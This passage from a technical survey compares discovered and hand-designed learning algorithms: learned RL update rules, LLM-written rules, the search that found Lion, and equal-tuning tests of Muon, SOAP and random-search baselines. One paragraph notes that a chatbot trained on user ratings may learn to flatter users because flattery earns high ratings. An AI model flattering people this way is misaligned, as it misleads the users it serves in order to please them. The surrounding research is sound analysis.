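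Their experiments also show that a team's score can rise while one agent gets worse, because its partner's learning more than makes up for the decline. In the short navigation runs, the score of teams trained with Disco103 rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than before training.

### What remained human, and what people could explain

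People chose the games and designed the agent's architecture, the conventional predictions, the way agents move toward their targets, and the procedure for improving the meta-network. Their biggest contribution may have been the search space, which had to be broad enough to contain new rules but smooth enough for gradients to guide the search to useful ones. A rule based on a very different conception of learning would lie outside that space, and someone would need a new idea to expand the space to include it.

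Gradients also limit how the search explores. They improve one rule through a long series of small changes, whereas a research community pursues many incompatible ideas at once. Small changes alone are unlikely to keep producing new ideas indefinitely.

Some of the hardest problems in reinforcement learning come from the reward rather than the update rule. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings may start to flatter them, because flattery earns good ratings. With a more efficient update rule, it would learn to flatter them faster.

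After the search, the researchers studied the predictions that had no preset meaning. These often spiked shortly before important events such as large rewards. They also contained information about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be, and depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimates did. When the researchers altered later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed, which means the rule had developed its own form of bootstrapping.

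These findings partly explain the learned rule after the fact. They show what kind of information its predictions carry, but not exactly what each one represents or why this combination works so well. The rule also came to use bootstrapping, an idea from human-designed algorithms, although nobody had built it in. This is some evidence that the designers of those algorithms had understood something important about the problem.

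### Networks, formulas and code compared

A learned rule can be a neural network, a formula or a program. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding rules for several parts of reinforcement learning, including the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. They mostly trained networks with an evolutionary method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that did well. They also fitted formulas to these networks, trained new networks to imitate them, and asked a language model to write rules as code.

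| Method | New training runs needed | Time to find a rule | Ease of interpretation | Ability to use many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a network | Many | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Copy it into a network of the same size | None | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Fit a formula to it | None | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language model writes code | Few | Fast | Good | Medium |

No method was best on every task. When the task was to replace one part of PPO, the language model's rules did worst on the environments used in the search but best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks. The language model also wrote the best simple optimizers, but failed badly when the optimizer had a dozen inputs, many of them unfamiliar. Its code often produced errors even though the prompt explained what each input meant.

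In another case, the language model's optimizer transferred better than a learned network, but it was nearly the same as Adam, the standard hand-designed optimizer where the search had started. Its learning rate was also tuned separately for each environment. Much of its success therefore came from Adam and the tuning.

Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when a good starting rule exists and its settings can be tuned on the new task. They see learned networks as practically the only option for rules with many inputs. They left out direct evolution of formulas because it needs too many training runs. The search that found the optimizer Lion, for instance, evaluated 30,000 candidates in a single run. They learned each rule only once because of the compute required, so some differences between methods may be luck.

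### Language models that write update rules

Language models have improved much since that comparison, and researchers have given them larger parts of the algorithm to write. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved entire update rules and banned the standard human ideas, including actor-critic methods, temporal-difference learning and bootstrapped values. Each candidate went through 25 training runs, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors.

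The best two rules learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One of them scored 248 on a simulated swimming task, against 95 for PPO, the best of the designed rules. But on a walking task it scored 1,604, against 4,595 for SAC, another designed rule. The evolved rules' internal constants were tuned after the search, and the scores come from the best point in each training run, although performance often fell afterwards. The search had banned value estimates. Adding one to the best swimming rule lowered its best scores on three other tasks but made its results more consistent between runs.

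Sygkounas and colleagues describe their rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of learning. The ban removed some familiar ideas from the search, but the language model could still use many others.

In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for rules for training language models to solve mathematical problems. They started from GRPO, a designed rule that compares several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so better-than-average answers become more likely. A language model wrote 63 variants, and the best raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5.

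The improvement is less impressive in detail because most of it comes from five problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the number solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). Given how the overall score weights the tests, those five extra problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. The search also used the overall score to choose between variants, so selection bias probably inflates the chosen variant's score.

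The explanation is doubtful too. Xia and colleagues credit part of the gain to "analytic-variance scaling", which computes the spread of the rewards as √(average of squares − square of average). But this equals the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, both formulas give 0.433. The new rule handles cases with almost no spread differently and is stricter about the format of answers, so any real gain must come from changes like these. Xia and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses because they did not test each component separately.

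### Rules for games with hidden information

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to mix its actions unpredictably. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a family of algorithms, finds such strategies by playing against itself many times. For each decision, it adds up how much better or worse each action would have done than the current strategy, and this total is called the action's regret. In the basic version, actions with positive regret get probabilities in proportion to it, so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds.

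*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the code that accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. The evaluator ran each program for 1,000 rounds on four small games and measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Compared with human-designed versions of CFR, the winning program, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games. The search had not used 14 of those 18 games.

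Li and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. Without the component that tracks how much regrets fluctuate, exploitability rose about sevenfold on the four training games but only 7% on the test games. The evaluator was exact, so this difference came from the search fitting the program to its training games, not from noise.

The researchers kept only three ideas and built a simpler algorithm around them:

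- It ignores the first 500 rounds when averaging, so poor early strategies don't affect the answer. Removing this delay from VAD-CFR made exploitability about 100 times higher on the test games.
- It forgets negative regrets quickly, keeping only a third to a half of the old total each round, while keeping nearly all of the positive ones. An action that did badly early on can therefore soon return.
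- It gives extra weight to the latest regrets, in anticipation of what will happen next.

The human-simplified version's typical exploitability was about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games, but 24% lower on the test games, so the simplification had removed much of the overfitting. Some may remain, because the 500-round delay is exactly half the length of the evaluator's runs, and a different delay might suit longer runs.

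The same approach worked for PSRO, a family of algorithms that builds up a pool of strategies by repeatedly adding a best reply to a mixture of them. Again, the researchers' simplified version did slightly better on test games than the evolved program. Li and colleagues conclude that such search is most useful for proposing combinations of mechanisms, which people can then test and simplify. Their evidence comes from a single evolutionary run for the reported algorithms and from games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They have no proof that the new algorithms always converge.

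## Found and designed optimizers tested under equal tuning

For years nearly everyone who trained large language models updated the weights with AdamW, a version of the hand-designed optimizer Adam. In 2023 Google researchers presented Lion, an optimizer found by searching over programs, which beat AdamW in most of their tests. Other researchers have since compared Lion with carefully tuned rivals, so both its discovery and its independent testing are documented, which is unusual for an algorithm found by search.

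### One step of AdamW and one of Lion

The gradient from a single batch of data is noisy, so both rules keep a running average of past gradients, called the momentum. AdamW also keeps a running average of their squares. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, sets out the full equations. With common settings, and leaving out corrections that matter mainly early in training, AdamW does the following for a weight w with gradient g:

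- m becomes 0.9m + 0.1g
- v becomes 0.999v + 0.001g²
- w becomes w − η × m/√v − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero.

Lion needs only the momentum:

- c = 0.9m + 0.1g
- w becomes w − η × sign(c) − η × λ × w
- m becomes 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount. It therefore needs a smaller learning rate and a larger weight decay than AdamW.

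Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a momentum of 0.02, an average squared gradient of 0.01 and a new gradient of 0.1.

| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Momentum blended with new gradient | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Direction | 0.028 ÷ √0.01 = 0.28 | +1 |
| Change from gradient | −0.00028 | −0.0001 |
| Change from weight decay | −0.00005 | −0.00005 |
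| New weight | 0.49967 | 0.49985 |
| Stored momentum | 0.028 | 0.0208 |

AdamW takes a small step here because this weight's gradients have been large compared with their average, which suggests they mostly cancel out. If the average squared gradient had been 0.0016 instead of 0.01, AdamW's step would have been about 0.0007, while Lion's would have stayed the same.

Lion also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one extra number per weight instead of two. Ranganath puts AdamW's extra numbers at about 8 GB for a model with a billion weights.

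### How the search found Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) represents optimizers as short programs. Each line applies one of 45 mathematical functions to existing variables and stores the result. A program receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two variables for storing history, the same number AdamW uses, so no candidate could need more memory than AdamW. Adding loops and conditional statements didn't improve the results.

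Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Chen and colleagues tested more than 2 million random programs on a cheap task, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. They therefore used a warm start, filling the initial population with 1,000 copies of AdamW. The search worked much like Co-Reyes and colleagues' search for reinforcement learning rules. It repeatedly chose two programs at random, altered the better one and discarded the oldest program in the population. Each alteration inserted a random line, deleted a line or changed one input to a line.

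Many changes produced programs that were broken or equivalent to one already tested. The software detected both without training anything. About 89% of programs duplicated earlier ones, and skipping them cut the computation roughly tenfold. A run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but scored only 20,000 to 30,000.

Each score came from a proxy task, which was to train a small network that one of Google's TPU chips could finish within 20 minutes. The full search, with five runs and a further round starting from the best result, took about 3,000 chip-days.

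Chen and colleagues also ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants, and gave it four times the computing power. The full search still scored much higher, so its advantage on the proxy tasks came from changing the rule itself and not just its constants.

### Overfitting to the proxy tasks

The networks people wanted to train could take more than 10,000 times as much computation as a proxy task. To see whether progress on the proxy carried over to larger tasks, Chen and colleagues also tested programs on a task about 500 times larger. In one run, scores on the larger task started to fall after 15% of the search, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, they started to fall at around 90%.

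Half of the 50 runs overfitted early. Those that overfitted later tended to find programs that did better on the larger task. The early and late runs couldn't be distinguished by proxy score alone.

The researchers dealt with this by adding a funnel. They tested programs with good proxy scores on a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times larger. This takes much less compute than scoring every candidate at full size, but it misses any rule that does badly on the small task, even if it would have done well on large ones.

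### What people removed from the winner

The winning program was messier than Lion. After software removed the lines that had no effect on the output, the program still limited the size of the gradient, took its arcsine, and applied a hyperbolic cosine to the update. The hyperbolic cosine was useless because the program overwrote the result on the next step. Chen and colleagues removed the limit and the arcsine after finding that quality did not drop without them.

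The winning program's central lines show that it came from AdamW. AdamW divides the momentum by the square root of a stored average of squared gradients. The winning program divided a blend of momentum and gradient by the square root of that blend's square. Dividing a number by its absolute value leaves only its sign, so people could replace three lines with one sign function.

They also merged two averaging steps into one. Two steps with constants of 0.9 and 1.1 are exactly equivalent to one with a constant of 0.99, which averages over roughly 100 training steps. But the search had produced constants of 0.899 and 1.109, which combine to about 0.997, an average over roughly 330 training steps. The published default therefore comes partly from the search and partly from human simplification.

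People had already designed a sign-based optimizer, signSGD, in 2018, and it also has a version with momentum. Lion's main addition is to use one blend of old and new gradients for the step and a different, slower one for the stored momentum. On one image classifier, AdamW reached 78.9% accuracy and Lion 79.5%, while versions of Lion with a single blend reached 78.2%. Nobody derived the two-blend rule in advance, and theorists only later proposed explanations of why it works.

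### The gains Chen and colleagues reported

Lion raised the accuracy of an image classifier with 87 million weights from 75.5% to 77.4%. On a large internal Google dataset, it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the computation. With Lion, an image generator reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps, and some language models trained up to twice as fast.

Lion's gains were uneven, though. With stronger data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), its advantage on the classifier shrank from 2 percentage points to 0.7. On ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the advantage was 0.1 points. In tests on three language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Lion predicted text no better than Adafactor, a designed rule that saves memory, although it did slightly better on a set of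 language tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Lion's advantage often disappears on large, high-quality datasets.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and the optimizers it was compared with, which is more than many optimizer papers do. But a team that has spent months on its own optimizer also chooses the tests and the other settings, so independent comparisons carry more weight.

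### Muon's rule

Muon, which appeared in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. A matrix strengthens inputs in some directions more than others. Suppose the momentum for a small layer is:

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

This matrix multiplies inputs along the direction (1, 1) by 3 and inputs along (1, −1) by 1. Muon evens out these two factors. Making both equal to 1 gives an orthogonal matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we instead take the sign of each entry, as Lion does, we get a matrix of four ones. It multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the update doesn't change how the layer responds to inputs along the second direction.

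Calculating the orthogonal matrix exactly is slow. Muon scales the momentum matrix X down and then applies this formula five times:

X becomes 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, the two strengths are 0.95 and 0.32 after scaling and end up at about 0.75 and 1.13. The result is only roughly orthogonal, but in trials, errors of up to about 0.3 did no harm.

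### How much of Muon came from theory

Muon's basic idea has clear precedents in theory. Shampoo, a rule from 2018, keeps running statistics on how the rows and columns of a layer's gradient vary together, and uses them to rescale each update. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that if Shampoo uses only the current gradient instead of running averages, its update is exactly the orthogonal matrix that Muon approximates. The formula Muon applies repeatedly also comes from known mathematics, and theorists had recommended it for Shampoo before Muon existed.

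Muon's developers settled many of the details by trial. They applied momentum before making the update orthogonal because this did better than the reverse order, which an earlier rule had used. They chose the formula's coefficients with an ad hoc numerical search. They also found that the network's input and output layers should still use AdamW, which theory had predicted only for the input layer.

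Even the size of Muon's steps is unsettled. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, offers three options. One follows a theoretical derivation, another follows the original code, and the third matches AdamW's typical step size so that users can keep the settings they tuned for AdamW.

Much of the testing took place in a public contest that Keller Jordan, one of Muon's developers, started in 2024. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The table in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, lists the first records:

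| Change | Training time |
|---|---|
| Starting code, with AdamW | 45 minutes |
| Better learning rate and a known improvement to the network | 31.4 minutes |
| Muon | 24.9 minutes |

Muon cut the training time by about a fifth. The record before it had cut the time by almost a third without a new optimizer. Anyone comparing Muon with the starting code would have credited it with both improvements.

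A contest helps with this problem because each entry has to beat the previous record, and many people have a reason to improve the baseline. AdamW takes less time per step than Muon, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much from each step would have set a record by switching back to it. Seven people set the next 12 records, all using Muon. This is good evidence that Muon is better for that task, but the task involves only one small model and one dataset.

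In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents searched for optimizers on the same task, using a version of the contest that counts steps instead of time. In about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, they reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining published methods, but they kept adding components and seldom checked whether old ones still helped. A thorough round of removals saved about 20 steps. When the instructions required genuinely new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

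### Eleven optimizers, each tuned separately

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Lion and Muon. They trained language models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights, using one to eight times the standard data budget of about 20 tokens per weight.

The researchers tuned each optimizer separately. AdamW had eight settings to tune, including learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss (the model's prediction error), and continued until no change helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. For models with 1.2 billion weights, they predicted the best settings from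 the trend. A full round of tuning for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

Tuning one setting at a time can miss good combinations of settings, as Hoos warns about algorithm design in general. But all the optimizers were tuned the same way, so the comparison is much fairer than if only the new one had been tuned.

Wen and colleagues measured an optimizer's speed by estimating how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach the loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the other optimizer is 1.4 times as fast.

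The table compares their results with earlier claims for language models.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed relative to AdamW | Speed under equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | Up to 2 times | Between 5% slower and slightly faster |
| Sophia | 2 times | No significant gain below 0.5 billion weights |
| SOAP | 1.4 times | About 1.3 times on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Muon | 2 times | About 1.3 times on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

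No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones all treated weights as matrices. One of them, SOAP, is a relative of Shampoo. It rotates the gradient so that its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies an Adam-style update and rotates the result back. Rules that update each weight separately, such as Lion, all performed similarly to AdamW. Lion fell further behind as models grew, though it still saves memory.

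At 1.2 billion weights, the faster training no longer led to better results on other tests. With the largest data budget, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten language benchmarks, and those trained with Muon averaged 67.0%. NAdamW, a small change to AdamW based on an idea from 2016, was about as fast as Muon at this size.

### How an untuned baseline produces a speed-up

Many optimizer papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that for a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore seem twice as fast as AdamW with the copied settings without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

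Comparing optimizers at the same settings can still be unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. In one test, doubling SOAP's learning rate eliminated its lead over another optimizer.

The SOAP paper tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW work best with an unusually low learning rate. Careful tuning therefore can't make up for a flaw in the rest of the setup.

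The ranking of optimizers can also change late in training, when the learning rate is usually reduced gradually. Some optimizers improve quickly at first and then level off, so a comparison halfway through may favour one that ends up worse.

Controlled tests can still give conflicting results. Another benchmark from 2025 found that Mars, a variant of AdamW, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because that study's main experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while theirs used at least 400,000. Mars reduces noise in the gradient, which is greater with small batches. If they are right, neither study is wrong, and the best optimizer depends partly on how much hardware people have.

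### Does Muon's advantage disappear in larger models?

Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as models grew, and Wen and colleagues extrapolated this trend to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with the standard data budget. In tests on larger models, however, Muon has mostly done better than AdamW.

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 8 to 72 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. The difference was clearest with large batches, of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results deteriorated. Large batches matter because they let a company spread training over more chips. However, the researchers set the learning rates so that the optimizers' updates had the same typical size, instead of tuning each optimizer separately. This is reasonable at such a scale but gives weaker evidence than a full search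 of the settings.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the shrinking lead and a possible remedy. Modern language models rescale the signals between layers, so multiplying all the weights in a matrix by the same number often changes almost nothing. The matrix's direction matters more than its size. If a matrix has size 10 and an update has size 0.1, the direction can turn by about 0.01 radians. If the matrix grows to size 20, the same update turns it half as far. Weight decay indirectly controls the turning speed by keeping the matrix from growing.

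Hyperball gives each update to a weight matrix a fixed size relative to the matrix, then scales the matrix back to its original size. It works with any optimizer. On a model with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its lead grew with longer training.

Hyperball also makes tuning easier. As models got deeper, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and three to four without it. An error in the learning rate can reverse a ranking of optimizers, so a rule whose best learning rate changes little is easier to compare fairly and needs less retuning.

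In a test on a model with 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. People chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this result is less protected against unequal tuning than those of the smaller tests. It is also unclear whether the 20–30% gain would hold at the model sizes NVIDIA used.

Hyperball is a good example of design improving on trial and error. It builds on earlier theory that explained what weight decay does in these networks, and it controls that effect more directly.

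### Equal data and equal time

Wen, Hall and colleagues measured training in tokens rather than hours, citing earlier reports that good code keeps the overhead of matrix-based rules below 10%. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) measured both tokens and hours on a single GPU. They compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image classification tasks, trying 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer on each task. They then trained five pairs of models per task, with both models in a pair starting from the same weights and receiving the data in the same order. They looked at the test data only after fixing all their choices.

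With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, the result depended on the task. The table shows the average difference in loss over all of training.

| Task | Equal data | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | Muon better by 3–4% | AdamW better by 7% |
| Larger language model | Muon better by 3–4% | AdamW better by 3% |
| Images, balanced classes | Muon better by 17–22% | Muon better by 20% |
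| Images, unbalanced classes | Muon better by 17–22% | Muon better by 22% |

Updating the weights took 56–70% of the training time with Muon and 6–9% with AdamW. Muon therefore processed less than half as much data per second. Its advantage per token made up for this on images but not on language.

These tests are close to a worst case for Muon. Its extra arithmetic, as a share of an ordinary training step, is at most about five times the network's width divided by the number of tokens in a batch. In the public contest, the width is 768 and a batch has 524,288 tokens, so the share is under 1%. Akhtar and colleagues' larger language model has a width of 384 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, so the share could be up to 47%. They also used Muon's basic reference code, and they warn against applying their timings to large models.

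They also estimated how much limited tuning worsens each optimizer's results. With one randomly chosen combination of settings, Muon's results were on average 13.7% worse than its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten combinations, the figures fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. Someone who can do only one or two training runs may therefore do better with AdamW, even if Muon is better when both are well tuned.

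### What equal tuning reveals about a discovery

A discovery paper usually compares a new rule with an old one, each with its own settings. The difference in results reflects the rule, the tuning, the choice of task and, for a rule found by search, selection bias. Tuning both rules equally and testing them on tasks not used in the search removes much of this confusion.

In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025), an evolutionary search combined familiar ingredients, such as momentum and signs, into an optimizer that scored 7.7% higher than Adam on a standard set of small images. But the search had scored candidates on the test images of the same three datasets used in the final comparison. It had also tuned the new rule's learning rate and schedule, while the paper describes no tuning of the baselines. Each final training run lasted only 1,000 steps. Marfinetz acknowledges that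 the result comes from a single search and that the comparison leaves out Lion and other modern rules. The new rule may be better than Adam, but its higher score could instead come from better settings for short runs.

The evidence for Lion is much stronger. Lion roughly matches a well-tuned AdamW and uses less memory, while a random search through 2 million programs found nothing nearly as good as AdamW. But for language models, the large speedups did not hold up when the optimizers were tuned equally, and the optimizers that did beat AdamW came from people who combined theory with many trials.

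The search's failure to find an optimizer as good as SOAP may reflect the search space more than the method, so it doesn't show that people are better than search at inventing optimizers. Chen and colleagues point out that their 45 functions lacked the operations needed to build advanced rules such as Shampoo, so the search could not have found Shampoo. They also note that their setup favoured rules similar to existing ones.

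## Random sampling against elaborate search methods

The searches that found Lion and the 48-product matrix scheme were also designed. Their developers had reasons for how they stored candidates, which ones they altered and when they discarded them. To find out how much these choices help, researchers can replace them with random sampling, give both methods the same budget and compare the results. They have been doing this since at least 2012, and random sampling has often come close to the engineered method or beaten it.

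### Training settings and network designs

Training a neural network requires choosing settings such as the learning rate. A common method was grid search, which takes a few values of each setting and tries every combination. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared this with trying combinations at random. Over the same range of settings, random search found neural networks that were as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time.

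Random search can beat a grid because it tests more values of each setting in the same number of runs. Suppose the learning rate matters a lot and the weight decay hardly at all. A grid with three values of each takes nine training runs but tests only three learning rates, three times each. Nine random combinations test nine learning rates. The gap widens with more settings. A 64-run grid over six settings tests two values of each, while 64 random runs test 64 values of each. Bergstra and Bengio found that most settings don't matter much, so a grid spends most of its runs on near-repeats. Criteo AI Lab's *Hyper-parameter optimization algorithms* adds that random search has this advantage when the settings are largely independent of each other. Purely random points also tend to leave uneven gaps, which more evenly spread sequences avoid.

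Bergstra and Bengio proposed random search as the baseline for adaptive methods, which use earlier results to choose the next trial. Adaptive methods sometimes clearly beat it. Bergstra's *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* reported that random search was good enough for ordinary networks on several datasets but unreliable for deep belief networks, an older type of network. On the hardest of those problems, two adaptive methods found significantly better settings than any previously reported. Both methods could take account of settings whose relevance depends on other settings, such as the size of a third layer, which is irrelevant in a network with two.

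Researchers in neural architecture search neglected random search as a baseline for years. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that some papers gave random search only a few trials. Others trained every candidate in full, although stopping weak candidates early can make random search orders of magnitude faster. Li and Talwalkar ran random search with early stopping, using about as much computation as DARTS, a leading architecture search method.

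On a text benchmark, random search found a network with a perplexity of 56.4, against the 56.3 published for ENAS, another leading method. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is split between, so lower is better. On an image benchmark, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS, though DARTS was better on both benchmarks.

Li and Talwalkar then modified random search to train one set of weights and share it among all candidates, as DARTS and ENAS did. Scoring many networks this way takes about as much computation as training one. This version of random search set a record for architecture search on the text benchmark and roughly matched DARTS on images. Much of the progress in architecture search had therefore come from reducing the computation needed to score candidates, rather than from better ways to choose them.

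Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent conference papers on new architecture-search methods supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly. Ten of the papers reported only the best network found, presumably from a single run. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own search with different random seeds, the results varied noticeably, so a gap of a few hundredths of a point between two methods means little.

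### Simulated robots

Reinforcement learning offered a harder test, because by 2018 its leading methods combined neural networks with value estimates and other elaborate machinery. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tried to make simulated robots walk without any of this. Their policy was a single table of numbers that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands by multiplication and addition. The search works as follows:

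1. Start with a table of zeros.
2. Draw a small random change for every number in the table.
3. Run the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted.
4. Do this for several random changes, then move the table along each one in proportion to the difference in reward.

If adding a change to the table earns 120 points and subtracting it earns 100, the method moves the table toward the addition. Only the directions it tries are random. Every score helps determine the next move, so the method is closer to evolutionary search than to independent sampling.

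Mania and colleagues refined the search by adjusting the step size to how much the rewards varied, putting all the sensor readings on a common scale and, in some versions, ignoring the changes that did worst in both directions. The table compares their rewards with those of the best deep reinforcement learning method they listed for each test.

| Robot | Simulated steps | Random search | Best rival |
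|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | about 120 (TRPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | about 2,300 (PPO) |
| Walker | 1 million | 894 | about 3,500 (PPO) |
| Walker | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 (SAC) |
| Cheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 (SAC) |

Random search won some of these tests and lost others, including the cheetah, which it lost by a wide margin. But it needed very little computation. Half of 100 runs taught a simulated humanoid to walk within 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors. An earlier and more complicated method of the same kind took about 10 minutes but needed 1,440 processors, and TRPO took about a day.

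These scores make the method look somewhat better than it is. Mania and colleagues averaged them over three random seeds and used the same three seeds to choose the method's settings, while the rivals' scores came from other papers. They then ran a much better test, trying the chosen settings on 100 new seeds. The search succeeded about 70% of the time on every robot except the walker, where the rate was only 20%.

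People also adjusted the evaluator. The standard humanoid task gives 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. The search kept finding policies that stood still, so Mania and colleagues left this bonus out during training.

Random search succeeds partly because it can search a smaller space. Most reinforcement learning methods explore by varying actions, and controlling a robot with six motors for 1,000 steps means choosing 6,000 numbers. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which exploring actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, while exploring the policy's parameters means searching 17. Much of the success came from choosing such a simple policy, which could not have been used for a task that requires seeing or planning.

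### Programs sampled from a language model

Code evolution systems have many more parts that might be unnecessary. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, has tens of settings for choices such as which old programs to show the language model and which model to ask. Gideoni and colleagues, some of whom worked at Sakana AI with ShinkaEvolve's developers, compared it with two baselines that each fit in a single file of code.

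In *independent sampling*, the language model writes up to 2,000 programs from the same prompt, and the evaluator picks the best. In *sequential sampling*, the model writes 20 programs, then another 20 after seeing three earlier ones that ran without errors, along with their scores. This continues for ten rounds, and then the process starts again from scratch. The method chooses the three programs at random, so unlike evolutionary search, it doesn't favour high scorers until the final selection.

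The main test used nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also been used on. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows five of the problems, and higher scores are better on all five.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
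| Spreading 11 points in a triangle | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

Over all nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. The average ranks were 2.3 for independent sampling, 1.8 for sequential sampling and 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve. Seeing earlier programs seems to help, but ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate way of choosing them brought no clear benefit. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem instead of about ten, because a computer can test many independent programs at once.

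AlphaEvolve's scores are included only for reference, since its budget is unknown and probably much larger. On the sphere problem, none of the $20 searches came anywhere near the already known arrangement of 592 spheres. The language model usually tried to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one.

### Changing the question

On one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, all the methods reached exactly the same score. The problem takes a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, and measures how far from zero each must go before it is never negative again. Mathematicians want to know how small the product of these two distances can be, so finding a function with a smaller product than the previous best is progress.

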